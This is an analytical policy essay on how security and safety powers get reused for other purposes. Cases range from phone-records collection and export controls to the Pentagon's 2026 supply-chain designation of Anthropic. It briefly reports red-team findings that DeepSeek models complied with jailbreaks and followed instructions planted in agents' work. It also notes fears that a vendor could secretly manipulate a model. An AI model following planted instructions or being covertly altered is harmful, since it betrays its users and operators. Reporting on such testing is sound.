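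Trump's lawyers argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, and suggested that courts should be especially sceptical when a president uses an alleged emergency to take over a power that belongs to Congress (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). Only three justices supported that part of his opinion (King, Farah and Clark, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, 2026). The three liberal justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The Court therefore rejected the tariffs without a majority for applying the doctrine to emergency powers.

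The doctrine has serious critics. It has no fixed test for what counts as "major", so judges have a lot of room to decide which policies qualify. Congress may also write emergency laws broadly on purpose, since it can't foresee every emergency. Judge Richard Taranto made this argument when the tariff case was before the appeals court. The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling* quotes his description of the Act as an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad emergency authority". His argument is stronger for sanctions, which Congress plainly had in mind in 1977, than for tariffs, because Congress has passed separate tariff laws with their own limits on rates, duration or procedure.

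The doctrine also works poorly against small abuses. An order that costs the whole economy billions is clearly major, but one aimed at a single company may not be. The customer that sued over Anthropic's models invoked the doctrine but dropped its case before a judge decided whether two AI models were important enough for it to apply.

Within hours of the ruling, Trump announced a worldwide tariff under another statute, a 1974 trade law. It caps the rate at 15% and, unlike the earlier statute, limits the tariff to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

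### Two controls that shrank

During the Cold War the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, to keep foreign governments from hiding their messages from American intelligence. By the early 1990s ordinary companies needed encryption too, and the rules in practice limited most mass-market software sold abroad to 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and a computer can try them all. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days on idle machines to break a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser.

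In 1996 the Clinton administration began using export controls on encryption to promote "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the keys to encrypted messages with legal permission. It offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop key recovery. American law did not restrict encryption inside the country, and Congress showed little interest in changing that. But few companies wanted to write one program for Americans and another for foreigners, so officials could use export licences to influence what Americans bought.

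This attempt failed for several reasons. Foreign companies sold strong encryption without US approval. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit message in 56 hours, which made the permitted strength look useless. Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit raised doubts about whether the government could legally require licenses for source code. Software companies lobbied hard against the controls, and in 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended relaxing them. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

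Many programs kept an "export-grade" option with weak keys for compatibility after the government abandoned the rule that led to it. In 2015, fifteen years later, researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using those keys, and Americans were among the people exposed.

The 2015 proposal on intrusion software came out of an effort, supported by many security researchers, to restrict European companies' sales of hacking tools to governments that spied on journalists and dissidents. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control systems that create or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs designed to evade a computer's defences and then extract data or take control. In May 2015 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, published a draft rule to implement this in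 the United States.

The definition fit spyware well, but it also covered much of the ordinary work of testing networks and demonstrating flaws. A researcher might have needed a licence to send exploit code to a foreign software maker so that it could fix the problem, and a company might have needed one to discuss a flaw with its own foreign engineers. Google said it could need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. BIS received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical.

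Nobody had yet used the control against the wrong people, so it was badly drafted more than repurposed. BIS withdrew its draft rule, and the US government renegotiated the control's wording with its partners. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, advised the American delegation. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response. BIS published a much narrower American rule in 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

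BIS heard most of the objections to its definition through a comment period that the law did not require. If an official had put the same definition in a private letter to one company, the official would have heard from that company's lawyers and perhaps nobody else.

### What the reused powers had in common

The speed with which anybody limited these powers varied enormously.

| Power or system | Created | Other use began | First important limit |
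|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 phone records | 2001 | 2006, secret until 2013 | 2015 |
| Cleanfeed | 2004 | 2011 | Costs moved to rights holders in 2018 |
| TraceTogether data | 2020 | Disclosed in January 2021 | February 2021 |
| China's 48-hour rule | 2021 | Apparently from the start, documented in 2023 | None known |
| Emergency economic powers | 1977 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Encryption export controls | Cold War | 1996 | 2000 |
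| Intrusion software rule | Drafted in 2015 | Never took effect | Withdrawn before use |

Secrecy explains some of the difference. Phone companies handed over call records under section 215 for seven years before the public learned of it, while Singapore's Parliament acted within a month of the disclosure. But the tariffs were fully public and still lasted a year.

In most of these cases, the original power or tool was broader than its stated purpose. A power to collect "relevant" records can cover anybody's records. A filter that can block one web address can block another, and a Bluetooth log that places an infected person near a stranger can do the same for a murder suspect. This generality is often what makes the tool useful, so telling officials to build narrower tools can only partly prevent reuse. Cleanfeed, for example, could not have kept up with new child abuse sites if its list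 had been fixed.

The people who promised restraint also tended to lack the power to guarantee it. BT's director sincerely believed that the company could switch Cleanfeed off, and Balakrishnan had apparently forgotten a police power that had been law for years. Neither man seems to have lied, so the public learns less from judging an official's honesty than from reading the statute.

Once a tool exists, using it again takes little extra work, and that can become a legal argument for further use. Arnold was unusually frank about this in his 2011 judgment. Because BT already ran a filter, a judge could treat a further block as a small request, whereas an order to build the filter would have looked like a heavy burden.

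Perhaps the most useful difference between these cases is whether the people harmed knew about it and could fight back. The *Clapper* judges noted that phone companies had little reason to contest orders for their customers' records. The companies didn't want to antagonise the government, and the statute protected them from liability if they complied. The customers had a reason to object but didn't know about the orders. The encryption controls, intrusion software controls and tariffs fell on companies that knew what they were losing and could afford lawyers or lobbyists, and all three shrank. BT, however, fought in court and lost. There are too few cases to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to ask whether the people harmed by any new power will find out.

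These cases don't show how often officials use safety powers for other purposes. Most are well known because something went wrong, and a power that officials used as promised rarely attracts a lawsuit, a leak or a think-tank report. The same five scandals could come from a country with ten such powers, which would have a serious problem, or from one with five hundred, which would have done rather well.

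Lists of safety powers used for other purposes leave out cases like Australia's contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, which is far less well known than Singapore's TraceTogether. In May 2020, weeks after the app's launch, Parliament made it a crime to use its data for almost anything except contact tracing, punishable by up to five years in prison. A later review found that intelligence agencies had accidentally collected some of the data along with other material, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it.

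The bias can also run the other way, because some reuse stays hidden. Without Snowden's leak, section 215 might still appear to have been used only as intended. A better estimate would list powers when legislators create them and follow each one, whether or not anybody complains. The courts' reports on delayed-notice warrants come close to this for one power, since judges must report every request. Official counts can also mislead. The government told Congress that it had applied for 212 orders for business records in 2012, but a few of those orders covered the phone records of millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

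## Have AI safety and security claims already served other purposes?

The AI cases are newer than the surveillance and export cases. Listing only the alarming ones would be one-sided, so this section applies the same test to every case, including those that fail it. A case counts as reuse if officials justified a power or an institution by one purpose, used it for another, and left evidence that the original justification made the other use possible. The last condition is usually the hardest to establish, because officials may dislike a company and separately worry about its product.

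The test doesn't ask whether the use was lawful, since the delayed-notice searches that American agents ran against drug dealers were lawful too.

### How a contract dispute became a security finding

The best-documented case began in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

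In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that they can't do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth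 announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The paperwork followed on Monday, 2 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, finished a four-page risk assessment. Hegseth signed the formal designation a day later. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He also wrote that the risk had grown out of "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation", partly because Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

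### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth used both supply-chain statutes, and a company has to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic did so on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the designation while the case continued | 8 April: three judges refused to suspend the designation |
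| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in early December 2026 | Blocked permanently | In force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

In April the D.C. Circuit (2026) left open whether the designation was lawful. The judges called the questions "novel and difficult" and accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that no later ruling could repair. They weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran. They also doubted how badly Anthropic was suffering. Its refusal had won it admirers, and Amodei had told staff that its app was second in the App Store.

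That order was cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it left the Pentagon's declaration in place, while Lin's injunction blocked the wider government ban. The two orders came within two weeks of each other and reached opposite interim results on the same facts.

By the time Lin gave her main ruling, the government had dropped much of its original case. Michael had warned of "backdoors" through which Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. But Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Government lawyers then argued that the real danger was a future version with something harmful built in. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try to add something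 harmful to an update, so the risk didn't explain why the Pentagon had singled out Anthropic.

Lin also found procedural failures. The rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon relied on Michael, its negotiator with Anthropic. Hegseth was required to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. His lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin held that the designation broke the statute and that officials had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She also wrote that the official reasons appeared pretextual. But Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

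In September, the D.C. Circuit's majority relied on the wider wording of the other statute, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute applies regardless of motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

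The courts also described the restrictions differently. Lin found that the military usage policy was purely a contract term, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Katsas stressed that Anthropic admits building restrictions into the model. Both can be accurate, because Anthropic trains Claude to avoid some tasks and also asks customers to sign a policy, but the contract dispute was about the policy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

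Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" that "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her dissent the other way round, apparently by mistake.) According to National Law Review, the majority's reading might make a company that sells software by subscription a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

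### The government's defence

Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions. If they meant the offer that way, it was a poor one, because a military can't pause an operation to consult its software supplier. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

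At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said Anthropic might go beyond objecting and "manipulate the software" so that it didn't work as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on bad intent. It argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk, and that officials who answer to the public should decide how to fight a war.

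These are good reasons to find another supplier, but weaker reasons for a formal finding of security risk. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. The government argued that ending its own contracts would not have kept Claude out of subcontractors' work, but Michael didn't mention that problem in his memo. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

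Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That is equally true of whichever model replaces Claude. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier in this respect than its rivals'.

### Was the designation reuse?

When Congress passed the older statute in 2010, it was worried that adversaries would use global supply chains to plant counterfeit parts or malicious code in military systems. Hegseth used it against an American company that had refused a contract term and that nobody had caught tampering with anything. The link between the refusal and his decision is unusually easy to establish because Michael cited the contract terms and the press coverage in the security assessment. Lin's ruling makes this the only AI case in which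 a court has found that officials used a security power for another purpose.

The newer statute is a harder case because, if the majority is right, Congress wrote a power broad enough to cover Anthropic and Hegseth used it lawfully. The use was still new. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that a tool associated with hostile or compromised suppliers can now be used against American ones whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. This counts as reuse too if we compare the power's stated purpose with its actual use, though a defender could say that the statute's wording had always covered such suppliers.

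Whether Hegseth was also punishing Anthropic for speaking out is less certain. The courts disagreed about bad motive because the statutes are worded differently, but that doesn't explain why they disagreed about speech. Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time, such as Hegseth's post about "a master class in arrogance". The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic during years of its public advocacy. The timing supports both views. Hegseth first threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term. But newspapers had already covered the dispute for weeks.

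A concession by the government's lawyers slightly supports Lin's view. They wrote that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the danger, yet Hegseth had offered Anthropic that way out. It would help to compare Anthropic with a company that quietly refused the same terms, but there may not be one, since Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised such concerns.

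The label still bars Pentagon contractors from using Claude in work for the department, though they can use it elsewhere and other agencies can still buy it. Since Claude may be built into a payroll tool or a third-party program, some contractors may find it easier to drop Anthropic altogether. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company about the government's actions before Lin's injunction.

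On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample to predict from.

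On 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was a risk because its terms of service rule out things the Pentagon needs, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He was plainly saying that the label rests on the contract dispute. His examples of forbidden uses, battlefield management and weapons development, go beyond the two restrictions in the court record.

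Ten days earlier, a think tank aligned with Trump had urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic had published those warnings to argue for safety rules, and the think tank used them to argue for excluding the company.

### Political content

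China's rules are often cited as a warning about where security reviews lead. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how the Chinese government began registering algorithms in 2022 and in 2023 required security assessments of generative AI offered to the public. According to Loesel, these were light requirements that companies met after launch, until regulators in effect turned registration into a licence by withholding approval from models that didn't reflect "core socialist values".

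His account is persuasive about the change from registration to licensing, but less so about the political test. The 2023 measures already required generative AI to uphold core socialist values, and an early 2024 technical standard listed violations of those values first among security risks. Under that standard, a developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and answer nearly all of another set, so that it can't pass by refusing everything sensitive.

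China's assessments therefore do not count as reuse, because the drafters treated political conformity as part of security from the beginning. The result may be no better for developers than if officials had diverted a safety power to political ends, but the remedy is different. A rule limiting officials to the stated purpose would not help, since that purpose already includes political conformity.

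In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Trump used the language of securitization when he wrote in the order that diversity, equity and inclusion policies pose "an existential threat to reliable AI". But he relied on the government's purchasing power rather than a security statute. He also told officials to allow exceptions for national-security systems, where ideological bias would be least tolerable if it were a security danger.

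The order also fails the test, because its political purpose is in its title and it transferred no existing safety power. Supporters can fairly say that a government may decline to buy a chatbot that distorts history, and critics can fairly say that officials will end up judging which answers are neutral. Both arguments are about government purchasing. The order is relevant mainly because its vocabulary reappeared seven months later, when Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" as he announced the ban on it.

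CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, came closer to using security testing for another purpose. CAISI's public role at the time was to test models for security problems, and much of the evaluation did that. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models in the comparison. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. But CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

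CAISI had a reason to measure this, since Chinese law obliges developers to follow the party's line and a foreign buyer might want to know how much of it reaches the answers. The White House had also openly asked for the measurement two months earlier in its AI Action Plan. But CAISI did not score American models for repeating their own government's claims. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promoted the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a sales argument as well as a security one.

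I would call this an open widening of a security body's job, with some trade promotion added. It would become reuse if officials used the political scores to justify a security restriction that the hacking results didn't support. This matters now because the government has imposed supply-chain restrictions on DeepSeek. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, see them as the latest sign that supply-chain powers are becoming more important. DeepSeek, as a Chinese supplier, is much closer than Anthropic was to what Congress had in mind in 2010.

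### From "safety" to "security"

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later he cited national security in the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. By October 2026 the centre was called CAISSI.

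The British change narrowed the institute's work. The institute kept studying how to keep advanced AI under human control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on that problem. Its published tests of Mythos are among the best public evidence of what the model can do. On this record, the change did not redirect the institute from safety to another purpose.

The American change went further. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the government had told researchers working with the institute to remove "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their list of aims and to work on reducing "ideological bias". When Lutnick renamed the institute, he also gave it the task of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. This added a commercial purpose to a body founded to find out whether those companies' products are dangerous. The case meets part of the test, but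 officials announced the change, so the evidence shows a government openly replacing one purpose with another.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the harm goes beyond names. They compare today's talk of an AI race with the early nuclear age. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, helped develop formal risk analysis during the real arms race with the Soviet Union. He distinguished the risk that a society will tolerate from the threshold above which somebody must act. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. Engineers could calculate the risk, but in a democracy elected representatives and regulators had to decide how much was acceptable.

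On their account, AI developers and some safety organisations now invoke a race with China and speculative catastrophes to argue for quick military adoption. These groups also use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", in looser senses that let a system pass without meeting the old standards. As a result, weapons and command systems could fail in war or be subverted by an enemy, which would leave the country less secure.

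The historical comparison is the most useful part of the argument because it shows that officials kept strict thresholds under far greater military pressure. The causal claim is harder to establish. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that no government has agreed on a risk threshold for AI, so they are describing a missing threshold more than a lowered one. Their comparison of definitions can show that terms have changed meaning, but not that talk of a race with China caused the change. Commercial haste or unfamiliarity with engineering practice could also have caused it.

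The Anthropic dispute, a year later, gives Khlaaf and Myers West a better example than any in their argument about terminology. Anthropic said that its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon treated the refusal as a security risk. The Pentagon replies that it tests every model before use and that the law already limits what it may do with one. Still, officials answered a developer's safety judgement about its own model with a claim about national security. Khlaaf and Myers West would be less comfortable with the fact that the technologists were the ones arguing for caution.

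Defenders of the security institutes say that somebody has to do this work. Outsiders can't easily test whether a model helps with a nerve agent or an attack on a power grid, and developers will share unreleased models and sensitive findings only with a body they trust to keep secrets. They add that a small staff may do better with a few severe dangers than with every complaint about AI. This convinces me that such bodies should exist, but not that they should be the only ones. If the institute that tests for hacking stops looking at discrimination or ordinary unreliability, a government can restrict a model as dangerous without checking whether it works.

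### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is using its long-standing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices.

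This looks more like ordinary enforcement than the reuse of safety claims for another purpose. A company that advertises strong safeguards makes a promise to its customers, and the FTC's job is to check such promises. Its interest in AI also predates the disputes of 2026. It began investigating OpenAI in 2023, under President Biden, and in 2025 it questioned seven companies about companion chatbots. The hacking incidents that the developers disclosed last summer fit this role less easily, because the victims were mostly other organisations and the commission would have to show that customers were misled or harmed.

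There are reasons to watch the FTC's AI probe closely. The commission's chairman sits on the president's AI task force. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. That shows the commission's investigative power can serve a political purpose, but not that the AI probe does. Evidence that it does would be questions about the companies' politics or Pentagon contracts, or a decision to pursue Anthropic while ignoring similar incidents at Google and Meta. The demands to people at other companies count against the idea that the FTC is singling out Anthropic, at least until their names are known.

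Even an honest probe has a cost, because it gives other developers one more reason to disclose less about their own incidents.

### Fears without a case

Some of the most common accusations have no actual case to support them yet, including Adam Conner's worry that a president could favour one party with early access to a powerful model. The names of the trusted partners would do much to settle that question, but the government has refused to release them.

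Loesel fears a slower change, in which officials might begin by asking a developer to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later administration could ask it to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy. Because the government could block a release and the revenue from it, the company would have a strong reason to comply. No developer has reported such a demand as a condition of release. The "woke AI" order does set conditions on what a model may express, but a company that fails to meet them loses only a government customer.

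The Pentagon's designation makes these fears more reasonable but doesn't confirm them. Officials stretched a security power to cover a dispute with an AI company, and an appeals court allowed it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. So far, though, Anthropic is the only American AI developer publicly known to have received the label.

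## Which safeguards have limited reuse?

Legislators can try at several points to stop officials from extending a security power beyond its original purpose. They can have someone check the claim of danger before officials act on it, make officials write down their reasons, or let a judge review the order. Later, they can rely on limits to the power's purpose, inspectors who look for misuse, and an expiry date. Most of the evidence about these safeguards comes from outside AI, and some have worked much better than others.

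### Testing the claim

Independent experts can test a claim before it becomes an official finding, without publishing secrets. But they can vouch only for what officials let them examine. In 1993 the American government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave investigators a way to obtain the keys. The NSA had classified the chip's cipher, so five outside cryptographers examined it privately. They reported that it was strong, and nobody has publicly broken the full cipher since the agency released it in 1998. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the feature that gave investigators access. The panel's report had covered only the cipher, and Blaze found the weakness because he could experiment with the device himself.

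It also matters who employs the testers. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator, which can suspend a pilot's licence, started the system in 1975 but handed it to NASA a year later because pilots didn't trust the regulator with their reports. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator has promised not to use them to punish people, except after accidents or crimes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since filed more than two million reports.

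This is good evidence that people disclose more when the body receiving their reports can't punish them. It may not carry over fully to AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and removing the name from a report would do little to hide which company it came from. In June 2026 the government lacked this separation, since CAISI and the bureau that restricted Anthropic's models both answered to the commerce secretary.

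### Reasons, criteria and comment

Written reasons give a judge something to compare with the facts. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department's plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The department said it needed the answers to enforce voting-rights law, but its records showed that the secretary had wanted the question before looking for a justification. Michael's memo on Anthropic helped Judge Lin in the same way. Published criteria also let a company show that a rival with the same abilities went unpunished.

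Public comment helps most with badly drafted rules, as it did with the intrusion-software proposal. But agencies can skip it when they find "good cause", such as an emergency. Congress's audit office found that agencies published about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them. Agencies often invite comments afterwards, but people can then point out errors only after the rule has begun to affect them.

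The most demanding procedure comes from a case about films. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set conditions for any system of licensing speech:

- The censor must promptly either grant the licence or go to court.
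- The censor, not the speaker, must prove that the law permits a ban.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide quickly.

The justices reasoned that because a censor's job is to censor, a censor is likely to value free expression less than a judge would. They also worried that delay would make many exhibitors give up, since in the one earlier Maryland case on record, a film's distributor had waited six months for a final ruling in its favor. The conditions make delay work against the government, because officials who do nothing cannot block a film.

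Courts have since set specific deadlines for acting "promptly." In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to go to court after seizing allegedly obscene material, and gave the courts 60 days to decide. The safeguards are compatible with licensing, since Maryland rewrote its law and kept its censors until 1981, but they make it harder for officials to block something by not answering.

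AI developers could claim this protection only against rules aimed at the content of a model's output. Mark and Scher think rules about biological weapons could well count as such rules, since testers would have to filter a model's text by subject.

### What judges do with secret evidence

Judges often defer to the government on national security because they have no intelligence sources of their own, voters can't remove federal judges, and a mistake could cost lives. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful conflict resolution to groups the government had designated as terrorist. As Mark and Scher point out, the government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States.

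Deference is riskiest when judges don't look at the evidence. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in the crash, without reading the report itself. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret. A later court still refused to find that the air force had deceived the justices.

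In 2008, a federal appeals court read the classified evidence against Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur from China whom the United States was holding at Guantánamo Bay. The government argued that its claims were reliable because several intelligence documents repeated them. The judges said that repetition proves nothing if every document relies on the same source, and they rejected the finding that Parhat was an enemy combatant.

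Guantánamo detainees won most of the early rulings once trial judges began to examine their cases. In 2010 and 2011 the appeals court told trial judges to give the government's intelligence reports more credit, and detainees then lost nearly every case. The detainees with the strongest cases may have gone first, which would explain some of the change. But the change still suggests that letting judges read the evidence does little good if they have to presume it is accurate.

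Courts have recently been more willing to check the government's security claims. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) notes that judges often treat a direct challenge to an emergency declaration as a political question, which they won't decide. They have still examined how officials used their powers. A judge appointed by President Trump blocked him from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon, calling his assessment of the protests there "simply untethered" to the facts. Five courts stopped the administration from halting offshore wind projects, although it cited national security.

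The protests in Oregon were public, so the president's claim was fairly easy to check. A claim about an unreleased AI model would be much harder to check, and a judge would probably need a technical expert as well as the secret file.

### Limits on purpose

A purpose limit is enforceable when a law lists the permitted uses, overrides older laws that would allow others, and punishes officials who go beyond that list. Australia's law on its contact-tracing app met all three conditions, while Singapore's original promise met none.

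Without safeguards, officials can use a power well beyond its original purpose. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those who had planned or aided the attacks, or harboured the people who did. It had rejected a broader text that would have covered terrorism in general. According to *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025), presidents have since invoked the authorisation nearly forty times, for operations in countries including Niger, Somalia, Yemen and Libya. They read it as covering "associated forces" of Al Qaeda, a phrase that isn't in it, and eventually the Islamic State, a group that did not exist under that name in 2001. Most of the scholars who examined its use against the Islamic State thought Congress had not authorised it.

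Legislators can also weaken a purpose limit by adding exceptions. European data-protection law bars organisations from reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the original purpose, but governments can legislate exceptions for policing and public security. The European Union built a fingerprint database, Eurodac, to decide which country should handle an asylum claim. In 2015, a change in the law opened it to police investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. A purpose limit in a statute can therefore force a public decision about a new use, but it can't guarantee that legislators will reject that use.

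### Inspectors and reports

Someone has to discover misuse before a court or a legislature can stop it. In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to audit the letters that the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval. The inspector reported in 2007 that agents had also obtained phone records with more than 700 "exigent letters". Many of these cited emergencies that did not exist, or promised subpoenas that nobody had requested. The FBI then banned exigent letters. This is one of the clearest cases of a safeguard exposing officials who had invented urgency, and it worked because the inspector could read secret files without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit.

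Inspectors depend on the government they inspect. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had exposed the weak results of the phone-records programme. Trump also removed three of the board's members, which left it without enough members to act.

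Reports to the legislature are cheaper and harder to abolish quietly, but they limit reuse only if legislators act on them. Congress receives yearly figures showing that agents use delayed-notice warrants mostly in drug cases, but has not restricted the warrants.

### Do expiry dates work?

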